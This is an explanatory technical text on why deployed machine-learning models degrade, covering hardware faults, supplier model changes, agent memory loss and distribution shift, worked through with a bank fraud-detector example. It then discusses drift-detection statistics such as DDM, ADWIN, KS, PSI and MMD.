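An operator can look for serving errors by replaying reference inputs through the same route that customers use. For the fraud detector, these could be past payments whose correct scores the bank recorded when it released the model. The bank should send them to every server, because if one server in 125 were faulty, 100 payments distributed at random would miss it about 45% of the time. The bank can also use a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, to check that each server has loaded the right model file, though this can't detect software that misuses the file.

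### Silent hardware errors

Sometimes a chip gets the arithmetic wrong and nothing reports an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Its effect depends on which bit is wrong. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Many servers use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can detect and repair flipped ones. This doesn't help if the processor calculates the wrong number, because the memory will store that number without detecting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing components and manufacturing defects among the causes of such errors, and notes that the resulting faults can be permanent or intermittent.

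*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported that Google had found a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, according to *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021). One of them calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156.

If one processor in 1,000 were faulty, a bank with 20 processors would have about a 2% chance of having a faulty one, while a training run on 10,000 chips would include about ten. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) says that the largest training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. The Google and Meta studies covered general-purpose processors, so the rate for AI chips may differ.

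To study how hardware faults affect training, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used faulty production hardware and examined single calculations, single parameter updates and longer stretches of training. Other researchers inject artificial faults, which gives them more control. According to *LLM-PRISM*, most earlier work on deep learning studied transient faults, although evidence from real training runs also points to permanent defects that disturb parameter updates without being detected.

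The size of an initial error is a poor predictor of the harm it eventually causes. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. An error can persist in Adam, a common training algorithm, because Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of recent gradients, the numbers that determine how to change the parameters. With Adam's usual settings, if a fault changes one gradient from 0.01 to 1,000, that parameter makes a few oversized moves and then hardly moves. It takes about 15,000 steps to return to half its normal speed. Training programs often cap gradients, which limits this damage, but a wrong value below the cap still gets through.

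In tests on two language models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, frequent faults made unprotected training diverge. The method proposed in *TrainSDC* prevented this with limited overhead, but the result may not hold for much larger training runs.

Operators can watch for sudden changes in training error, but small corruptions may not cause any. A more direct check uses a property of matrix multiplication. If *C* = *AB*, adding up the rows of *A* and multiplying the result by *B* must give the same answer as adding up the rows of *C*:

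A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of *A* add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this by *B* gives (62, 72). The rows of *C* also add up to (62, 72). If the chip had computed 51 instead of 50, the rows of *C* would add up to (62, 73). For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, but it has to allow for rounding, so it misses very small errors.

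Running each calculation twice catches more faults but takes about twice as much computation. The second run should use a different chip, because a permanent defect may produce the same wrong answer twice. It should also add numbers in the same order, or harmless rounding differences will look like faults. When a check finds a fault, operators typically pause training, locate the bad chip and return to a copy of the model saved before the error.

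An attacker can also flip bits on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that it disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on GPU memory, flipping eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000. It also showed how a malicious user of a shared GPU could tamper with another user's model. A single flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, about the same as random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

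Nvidia confirmed the findings and pointed customers to error-correcting memory, SecurityWeek reported. That defence suits this attack because the attacker changes bits already in memory. Lin and colleagues found that error correction could slow a model by up to 10% on the A6000. Replaying a few reference inputs would also expose a collapse in accuracy to 0.1%, but only after it had happened. A bank that doesn't share its GPUs with strangers is at much less risk from this attack.

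### Changes by a supplier

An operator who rents a model over the internet may not know when the supplier changes it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. Its first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in that test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime", so the test showed a change in the model's usual answer but little about its mathematical ability. A later version of the study included composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The study also found that much less of GPT-4's code ran directly in June, but the June version had often added formatting marks around the code, and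 some of it ran once these were removed.

A change in a model's behaviour can break a product even when its ability is unchanged. If a bank's software is built to read a bare "yes" or "no" and the model starts adding an explanation, the software may fail even though the model's answers are as accurate as before. To check whether ability or behaviour has changed, the bank can adjust the instructions or the program that reads the answers, then repeat the test. If performance recovers, the model still has the ability.

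Many suppliers now let customers request a specific version of a model, which engineers call pinning. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison recalls Anthropic's assurance that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. He also describes how a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Pinning wouldn't have helped affected customers, because the weights hadn't changed.

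Products built on a model have even more settings that can change. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were facing long waits. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic says neither change affected customers who used the model directly through its API.

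An operator can therefore pin the model version, set the reasoning effort and instructions explicitly, and run a fixed set of questions every day through the same account that its product uses. The set has to be large, because detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% at two standard errors takes about 1,500 independent questions in each run. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so pinning mainly gives the operator time to test a replacement before releasing it in stages.

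### Errors in saved state

Some systems also save information from one use to the next. Suppose the fraud detector stores the average of each card's last 30 payments, and a cardholder normally spends $50. If a shop sends one $50 payment in cents and the system reads it as $5,000, the average rises to $215. It stays too high until 30 more payments have been made, and in the meantime a thief's $200 purchase looks ordinary. The bank can detect such errors by periodically recalculating the stored averages from the original payment records.

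AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, can save much more. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, created a benchmark called AgingBench to measure how agents get worse as their memories change. They generated conversations spread over 50 or 200 sessions, planted facts in them and asked about those facts at intervals. The model's weights stayed fixed, except that in one test they replaced the model that maintained the memory with another. They measured four kinds of loss:

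- **Compression:** the share of planted facts missing from the memory at the end.
- **Interference:** the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in the memory, as similar facts accumulate.
- **Revision:** the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an outdated value.
- **Maintenance:** the additional share of stored facts lost after the change of model.

Here are the results after 50 sessions for three types of memory, all using the model gpt-6-luna:

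| Loss | Search over all past messages | Notebook the model edits | Summary the model rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0% | 9% | 56% |
| Interference | 37 points | 3 points | 21 points |
| Revision | 54% | 6% | 13% |
| Maintenance | Not applicable | 18 points | 24 points |

A better model improves only the steps that the model itself performs. The model decided what to write down and delete in the notebook, so the notebook lost 76% of the facts with the older gpt-4o-mini instead of 9%. In one run, a single update removed 86 notes and left five. Searching past messages lost the same 37 points to interference with both models, because the search software selected which messages the model saw.

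Switching to a newer model can itself cause an agent to lose stored facts. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 as the model maintaining one kind of summary, the memory lost an additional 64 percentage points of its stored facts. Such effects varied widely. The 24-point loss in the table had a standard deviation of 50 points across the simulated histories, so it is a poor predictor of what would happen to any particular agent.

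Wrong answers often look normal. In one test, an agent was asked which bank was connected to the user's budgeting app, and with six of the seven memory systems tested, it named a bank connected to someone else's app. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the question, first giving the agent all the relevant items from its memory, then the relevant original messages. With three systems, the items from memory were enough for a correct answer, so the search had not retrieved everything needed. With the other three, the agent needed the original messages because the memory had not preserved the necessary information.

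An operator that keeps the original messages can use the same method. Suppose an agent answers 60% of test questions correctly in normal use, 85% when given the relevant stored items and 98% when given the original messages. Errors in searching the memory then account for 25 percentage points, errors in writing it for 13 and errors in using the information for 2. The operator can also ask these questions on a copy of the memory before changing the model.

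The benchmark packs many similar and changing facts into a short history, so real agents may degrade more slowly. But its main results are probably too optimistic in another respect, because accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues requested something that depended on a fact, such as an email to the user's nutritionist, instead of asking for the fact directly. Most of the failed emails still looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information.

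## How a changing world lowers a model's accuracy

A model can become less accurate even with correct inputs and working hardware, because the cases it receives have changed since its training. Cardholders buy different things, fraud becomes more or less common, and thieves find new methods. The bank can correct for some of these changes at once, but it must wait for new labels to correct for others.

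### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives how often each input *x* occurs together with each label *y*. For the fraud detector, *x* is the description of a payment and *y* is "fraudulent" or "legitimate". The distribution factors in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y*|*x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x*|*y*)

P(*x*) is how common each kind of payment is, and P(*y*|*x*) is the chance that a payment of that kind is fraudulent. P(*y*) is how common fraud is overall, and P(*x*|*y*) describes what fraudulent and legitimate payments look like. Each type of shift changes a different factor:

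| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Fraud example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of payment is | The fraud risk of each kind | More people shop online | Weight old payments by how much more common their kind has become |
| Label shift | How common fraud is | What fraud and honest payments look like | A leak of card numbers doubles fraud | Reweight by the new class frequencies |
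| Concept drift | The fraud risk of a given kind of payment | Possibly everything else | Thieves start imitating ordinary grocery shopping | Train on new labels |

Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens* that these shifts rarely occur alone. The distinctions between them still matter because each correction relies on something having stayed the same.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

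Suppose 20% of the payments the fraud detector checks are online, and it gets 0.3% of those wrong, compared with 0.1% of payments in shops. It then makes 600 mistakes online and 800 in shops, the usual 1,400 a day. If the online share rises to 50%, it will make 1,500 mistakes online and 500 in shops. The total rises to 2,000 a day even though the error rate for each kind of payment hasn't changed.

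The bank can predict the new total from its old labelled payments by counting some of them more heavily than others. Each payment gets a weight of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), where *p* is the old distribution of inputs and *q* the new one. Online payments get 50/20 = 2.5 and shop payments get 50/80 = 0.625, so the estimate is 600 × 2.5 + 800 × 0.625 = 2,000. This is importance weighting. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits Shimodaira (2000) with the underlying identity:

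E_q[loss] = E_p[loss · *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]

Here E_p and E_q are averages over the old and new distributions. In the new average, each loss has weight *q*(*x*)·P(*y*|*x*), which is the old weight, *p*(*x*)·P(*y*|*x*), multiplied by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). This step fails if P(*y*|*x*) has changed.

Estimating *q* requires new payments but not their labels. One method trains a second classifier to tell old payments from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a payment a probability *s* of being new, the payment's weight is *s*/(1 − *s*). An online payment would get *s* = 71%, and so a weight of 2.5 again.

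The bank can also use these weights when it retrains, so that the model fits the payments that are now common more closely. This helps most when the model is too simple to fit every kind of payment well. It doesn't improve a model that already gives the correct fraud probability for every payment, because covariate shift doesn't change those probabilities.

Weighting can't help with payments that never appeared in the training data. If the bank expands into a new country, *p*(*x*) is zero there and the bank has no old payments from that country to count more heavily. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that large weights can also greatly increase the variance of the result. In the online-shopping example, a million weighted payments give roughly as precise an estimate as 640,000 unweighted ones. If one kind of payment went from 0.1% of the total to 10%, its weight would be 100, and the million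 payments would be only about as informative as 92,500 unweighted ones. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) says that much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the user knows the ratio exactly. An operator can seldom be sure that either assumption holds.

### Label shift and precision

Label shift is most plausible when the label causes the input. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of diseases and symptoms. During an outbreak more people have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same. Likewise, if more thieves use stolen cards in the same old ways, the detector's recall stays at 80% and its false-positive rate at 0.12%. Its precision changes a great deal:

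| Frauds per day | Caught | Missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 1,201 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,200 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,199 | 57% |

If fraud doubled, a reviewer who saw only the flagged payments would think the detector had improved, even though the bank was missing twice as many frauds.

The scores need correcting too. By Bayes' rule, when fraud doubles, the odds that a payment is fraudulent also roughly double. A payment with a score of 0.40 has odds of 2 to 3, which become 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%. If the bank wants to flag every payment with at least a 10% chance of being fraudulent, it should now flag uncorrected scores above about 5.3%. P(*y*|*x*) has therefore changed as well, but only because the class frequencies changed. When retraining, the bank can get the same effect by giving old frauds a weight of 2 and leaving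 the weight of legitimate payments almost unchanged.

The bank still needs to know how common fraud has become. Lipton, Wang and Smola's method estimates this from the model's own outputs. If π is the share of payments that are fraudulent, then:

share flagged = 0.80·π + 0.0012·(1 − π)

When flags rise from 2,000 to about 2,800 a day, the solution is π = 0.2%, so fraud has doubled. With more than two classes, the method uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as this matrix is invertible. For two classes, that means recall and the false-positive rate must differ.

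The estimate can be wrong if its underlying assumption doesn't hold. If fraud stayed at 1,000 a day but Christmas shopping raised the false-positive rate from 0.12% to 0.20%, the detector would also flag about 2,800 payments. The method would then wrongly estimate that fraud had doubled.

### Concept drift

Imagine that 20,000 payments a day are small supermarket purchases near the cardholder's home, and 20 of them are fraudulent. Thieves discover that the detector never flags such purchases, and they start making 200 more of them a day in place of frauds that it used to catch. The total stays at 1,000 frauds a day, but recall falls from 80% to 60%, so the bank misses 400 frauds a day instead of 200. Precision falls from 40% to 33%, because the detector raises as many false alarms as before but catches fewer frauds.

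The fraud rate among these supermarket purchases has risen from 0.1% to 1.1%, while their share of all payments has risen only from 2% to 2.02%. Reweighting the old payments can't repair the model, because almost none of these purchases are labelled as fraud in the old data. New unlabelled payments aren't enough either, since honest shoppers could have made the extra 200 purchases. The bank needs labels from after the change. Labels take 60 days to arrive and the bank retrains monthly, so the first model trained on any confirmed example goes into use 60 to 90 days after the tactic appears. By then the bank has missed an additional 12,000 to 18,000 frauds. Drift alarms may alert the bank sooner, but they can't supply the labels.

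### The sepsis alert during COVID-19

Many American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to false alerts caused by the pandemic, which changed who was in hospital and how fever related to bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that made the decision.

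Suppose 20 of every 100 feverish patients used to have bacterial sepsis. If 100 feverish COVID-19 patients without bacterial sepsis then arrive, the share falls to 20 in 200, so the risk of sepsis for a patient with a fever drops from 20% to 10%. For a model whose only input is temperature, this is concept drift. If the model also received a COVID-19 test result, the risk for each combination of fever and test result could be the same as before, and the change would be covariate shift. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on the model's inputs. Adding an input can sometimes make an uncorrectable change correctable, but only if the training data covers the new combinations, and in early 2020 no hospital had COVID-19 patients in its training data.

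Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from the same model before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise in the last row. If only patients without alerts had left, the figure would have risen to just 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise must have come from new patients or from existing patients getting worse.

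Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so the additional alerts may have been correct. The figures confirm the nurses' complaint that there were too many alerts to handle, but they don't show that the model had become less accurate. Michigan had a good reason to switch it off either way, because even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward, and the hospital's procedures for responding to them assumed bacterial sepsis.

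### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The pandemic was a sudden change, as was American hospitals' switch to a new system of diagnostic codes in October 2015. Sudden changes are a problem for systems with delayed labels because the full loss of accuracy lasts until new labels arrive. For the fraud detector, the wait is the 60 to 90 days calculated above.

Gradual change is easier to manage. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of older models of heart disease risk, which became miscalibrated as more patients took cholesterol-lowering statins. If gradual change lowered the fraud detector's recall by one percentage point a month, monthly retraining would keep its recall about two or three points below that of a model trained on today's payments, rather than letting the gap keep growing.

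Recurring change brings back old conditions, as with influenza or Christmas shopping. The bank's newest December labels arrive at the end of February, when they are least useful. Last year's December payments are a better guide to this December than October's payments. An operator who discards old data to keep up with gradual change loses this information. Finlayson and colleagues suggest accounting for the seasons when retraining or using different models at different times of year.

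### How often models get worse

The most widely quoted figure on decay comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues observed decay in 91% of 128 cases. Each case paired one of four standard types of model with one of 32 datasets. For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments by training the model on one year of data up to a random date, then testing it on data from a random number of days later. They divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled.

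The study can't support reading the 91% as the share of deployed AI systems that fail over time, as people sometimes do. Vela and colleagues don't say how much worse a model had to become to count, so the figure may include slight losses. Every task was to predict a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, rather than to classify cases, as the fraud detector does. The 128 cases are also far from independent. Of the 32 datasets, 15 are flight delays at American airports and 11 are share prices, so a single industry-wide change could affect many of them at once.

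The researchers chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first, but most of the models still got worse. Some errors grew slowly, others jumped after a year of good performance, and some rose and fell annually even where the original data had no visible seasonal pattern. Sometimes the typical error barely changed but the spread between good and bad cases widened, which an operator watching only the average would miss. The amount of training history also affected the errors. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher peaks of error than one trained on a full year.

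The same drift can make one model inaccurate and leave another accurate. For example, a random forest predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so unlike a linear model, it can't predict a share price above the highest one it has seen. Vela and colleagues found a similar difference on weather data, where a neural network began to fail after about a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate. They argue, partly from such differences, that "AI aging" is separate from drift. But a fixed model's expected error can't change unless the joint distribution of inputs and outputs changes, so something in the weather data must have shifted, even if a graph of temperatures didn't show it.

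*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it did on patients from 2008–2010. An adaptation method that also used 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019 did about as well as ordinary training on data from 2008–2016.

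### Accuracy at launch and accuracy later

Should an operator choose the most accurate model, or a less accurate one that decays more slowly? Holzinger and Colletti compared many neural networks on three tasks. One was to classify American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. They trained each model on all the portraits up to a given year, tested it on every later year, and repeated this for each possible cut-off. These are some of the average results, where guessing would score 50%:

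| Model | Accuracy in the last training year | Accuracy in later years | Points lost | Share of accuracy above 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L, a large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S, pre-trained | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32, pre-trained | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 39% |
| MLP-S, a small, simple network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S, pre-trained | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

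Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that best fit the period of their training data lose accuracy fastest. They explain that convolutional networks rely on small local details, and the details that best separate men from women in one decade, such as hairstyles, may not do so in the next.

Their explanation is plausible, but their advice to give less weight to accuracy at launch doesn't follow from these results. The large convolutional network had the third-largest loss in points of the 21 models, yet it was still the most accurate in later years. It also started further above guessing than MLP-S, which started only 19.4 points above, so MLP-S's small loss in points was a larger share of its initial margin.

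Suppose a fraud detector catches 60% of fraud using lasting clues and another 20% using a habit of one gang. When the gang changes its habit, the detector's recall falls from 80% to 60%. A simpler detector that used only the lasting clues would have caught 60% throughout. It looks more stable, but the bank would have lost money by choosing it, because it would have missed the extra 20% before the change. The simpler detector is the better choice only if the outdated clue starts to cause errors in the other one, such as flagging honest customers.

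Sometimes the model that is more accurate at first becomes the less accurate one later. In Holzinger and Colletti's second task, models predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews from their text. Among models trained on reviews up to mid-2014, a recurrent network, which reads words in order, had a lower error at first than a large network that ignored word order (0.790 against 0.836), but a higher error on later reviews (1.073 against 0.972). With training data up to mid-2020, the recurrent network did better both at first and later. An operator who retrains monthly should usually prefer the model that is more accurate at first, while one who can't retrain for years has more reason to test candidates on data from well after their training period.

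Average decay also depends on which years are difficult. Almost all the models trained on portraits up to 2012 did better on portraits from the following year than on those from 2012, so their measured decay was negative, but only because the later portraits were easier for them.

### Do larger pre-trained models age more slowly?

Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained on a huge general dataset, hoping it has learned features that last. Holzinger and Colletti tested this by keeping such networks fixed and training only a small final layer. On the portraits overall, the pre-trained networks lost 7.9 to 10.4 points, while the convolutional ones lost 12.3 to 13.9. At the 1944 cut-off, however, the pre-trained networks lost more, an average of 21.4 points against 16.7.

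Model size made no clear difference to decay. Of the nine portrait networks, which ranged from 22 million to 93 million parameters, the smallest decayed the least and the second smallest decayed the most. The largest language network, DeBERTa-v3, was the most stable model tested on the reviews. But on the third task, sorting scientific abstracts by subject, it lost 6.5 points, while a network about an eighth of its size lost 2.8.

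The test also gave the pre-trained networks an advantage that a newly deployed model does not have, because their original training data came from long after many of the cut-off dates. A model "trained up to 2000" on scientific abstracts used a language network from around 2019, which had already learned much of the vocabulary of the two decades after 2000. These networks are also far smaller than current large language models, so the study does not show how quickly a large model loses accuracy after its own training data ends.

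### Training a model to last

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, tried to make slow decay a goal of training. "Adversarial" here means preparing for the worst plausible future, with no attacker involved. Their method, ADAPT, has three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Mix these models in different proportions, and keep the mixtures that still predict current cases well enough.
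3. Treat every remaining mixture as a possible future, and choose the model that does best in the worst of them.

They tested it on records of 412,943 mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, by predicting suicide attempts in the year after a randomly chosen visit. They measured performance with AUC, the same measure as AUROC, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. To measure ageing, they compared an old model with one trained in the year of the test:

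ageing loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

If a new model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.764, the loss is 12%. ADAPT and four alternatives gave these results:

| Method | AUC in the training year | Loss after 8 years | Average AUC on 2020 patients when trained on earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.7% | 0.881 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% | 0.846 |
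| TransGLM (current year, drawn towards similar past years) | 0.794 | 18.0% | 0.850 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | Over 17% | 0.829 |
| Maximin (worst case over all past years) | 0.730 | 5.2% | 0.808 |

Maximin decayed least but predicted worst, which is another reason not to judge a model by its decay alone. ADAPT predicted best and decayed fairly slowly. It also predicted best when the researchers applied the Massachusetts models to patients at Duke University's hospitals in 2020, with an average AUC of 0.800, compared with 0.771 for pooling. ADAPT outperformed training on the current year alone, which suggests that old data remain useful if the model can give less weight to the years that no longer fit.

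ADAPT's inventors ran this test themselves, using fairly simple models. AUC doesn't depend on how common suicide attempts are, so the results don't show how many false alarms a hospital would get, or how that number would change under label shift. ADAPT also prepares only for futures that resemble some mixture of past years. It might help the fraud detector when thieves return to an old tactic, but no mixture of past years would include an entirely new one.

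## Detecting loss of accuracy before the labels arrive

In the earlier example, the fraud detector's recall falls from 80% to 60% when thieves start imitating supermarket shoppers. The bank then misses an extra 200 frauds a day, which adds up to 12,000 in the 60 days it takes to get the first confirmed labels from after the change. An alarm on the third day would let the bank send more of these purchases to reviewers, but the bank would have to base it on something other than confirmed labels.

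### Monitors that use labels

Most drift detectors track a model's error rate, so they need true answers. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed one of the best known, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It keeps a running error rate *p* over *n* cases, along with its standard error:

s = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

DDM also stores p_min and s_min, the values of *p* and s when their sum was lowest. It then applies two rules:

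- Warning: *p* + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- Drift: *p* + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

After a warning, the program starts saving cases. If the error rate falls back, the program treats the warning as a false alarm. If the error rate reaches the drift level, the program trains a new model on the saved cases.

The bank could apply DDM to confirmed frauds and count each missed fraud as an error. After 10,000 frauds with 20% missed, *s* is 0.4 percentage points. Because *s* appears on both sides of the rules, *p* only has to reach about 20.4% for a warning and 20.8% for drift. If the miss rate then jumps to 40%, the warning comes after about 200 more frauds and the drift signal after about 420, or ten hours' worth. If the jump came after 1,000,000 frauds instead, the drift signal would take about 4,000 more, or four days' worth, because the longer record dilutes the new errors.

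ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced, largely avoids this problem. It keeps recent results in a window and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible split points. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. In its basic form, the threshold is:

ε = √(ln(4*n*/δ) / (2*m*)), where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

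Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each check. The open-source library Menelaus sets δ to 0.002 by default. With that setting, ADWIN would detect the jump from 20% to 40% after about 215 frauds if the window held 10,000 earlier ones, and after about 270 if it held 1,000,000.

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it raised more false alarms than DDM, which was slower. The results also depended on the model whose errors the detector tracked. On one simulated stream, DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with one type of model and 1,408 with another. Operators therefore have to test a detector with the model they use.

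ADWIN would raise its alarm about five hours after the first relevant labels arrived, and DDM about ten hours after, but this difference hardly matters to a bank that waits 60 days for labels. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls the lack of labels at detection time a major restriction on such methods.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Without labels, an operator can still check whether recent inputs differ from earlier ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for one numerical feature. For every value *x*, it compares the share of old cases at or below *x* with the share of new cases, and takes the largest gap:

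D = max |F_old(*x*) − F_new(*x*)|

Suppose 80% of old payments were for $50 or less, but only 70% of new ones are. If this is the largest gap at any amount, D is 0.10. With 1,000 payments in each set, any D above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000,000 in each, the threshold is about 0.0019, a difference usually too small to matter.

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. They sort values into bins and add up this quantity over the bins:

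PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

For the same two bins, moving from 80/20 to 70/30:

(0.70 − 0.80)·ln(0.70/0.80) + (0.30 − 0.20)·ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.013 + 0.041 = 0.054

A common rule of thumb treats population stability index (PSI) values below 0.1 as small and values above 0.25 as large. PSI measures the size of a change rather than its statistical significance, which suits large datasets. But the rule has no known false-alarm rate, and chance alone can produce a sizeable PSI in small samples.

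Both methods examine one feature at a time and can miss a change in how features combine. For example, large payments might move from daytime to night while small ones move the other way, leaving the overall distributions of amount and hour unchanged. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole cases, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

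MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

If the average similarity is 0.60 among old payments, 0.60 among new payments and 0.50 between old and new, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.20. To find out whether chance could explain this, the operator repeatedly shuffles the old and new payments together, splits them again, recalculates MMD² and checks how often it reaches 0.20. The number of similarity scores grows with the square of the sample size, so comparing a million old payments with a million new ones takes a trillion scores.

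Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran an early, influential comparison of such tests on two collections of small images. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating images, removing examples of one class and so on. These are the average shares of shifts detected:

| What the test compared | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, with a KS test for each | 36% | 54% | 72% |
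| The classifier's output probabilities, with a KS test for each | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Compressed images, with MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |

Using the classifier's own outputs, which an operator already has, worked best overall. But even with 10,000 images, this method detected only 54% of the small shifts. Most of these simulations altered at least 10% of the images, while the supermarket tactic affects only 0.02% of payments (200 in a million).

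A newer benchmark shows what detectors lose by ignoring labels. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then introduced an artificial change at a random point, repeating this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. They ranked 14 detectors on a score that combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of drifts detected. Here are some average ranks for sudden changes, where 1 is best:

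| Detector | What it monitors | Input features reordered | One class's labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| DDM | Errors | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs only | 1.0 | 13.1 |

ABCD(X) was the best detector when the benchmark reordered the input features and the worst when it changed only the labels. Monitoring the inputs also didn't reveal every change in them. When the benchmark removed all cases in which one feature was above its median, ABCD(X) had an average rank of 12.7, the second worst. The benchmark gave the error-based detectors each true label immediately after the prediction, an advantage the bank lacks.

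### Controlling false alarms

If the bank tests 200 features every day at the 5% level, it should expect about ten false alarms a day even when nothing has changed. The American Express paper *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes controlling false positives on very large datasets without immediate labels as extremely challenging.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each feature at 0.05/200 = 0.00025 limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% a day, but that still allows about 18 days with false alarms a year. The bank could also divide by the number of days, but then it would need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

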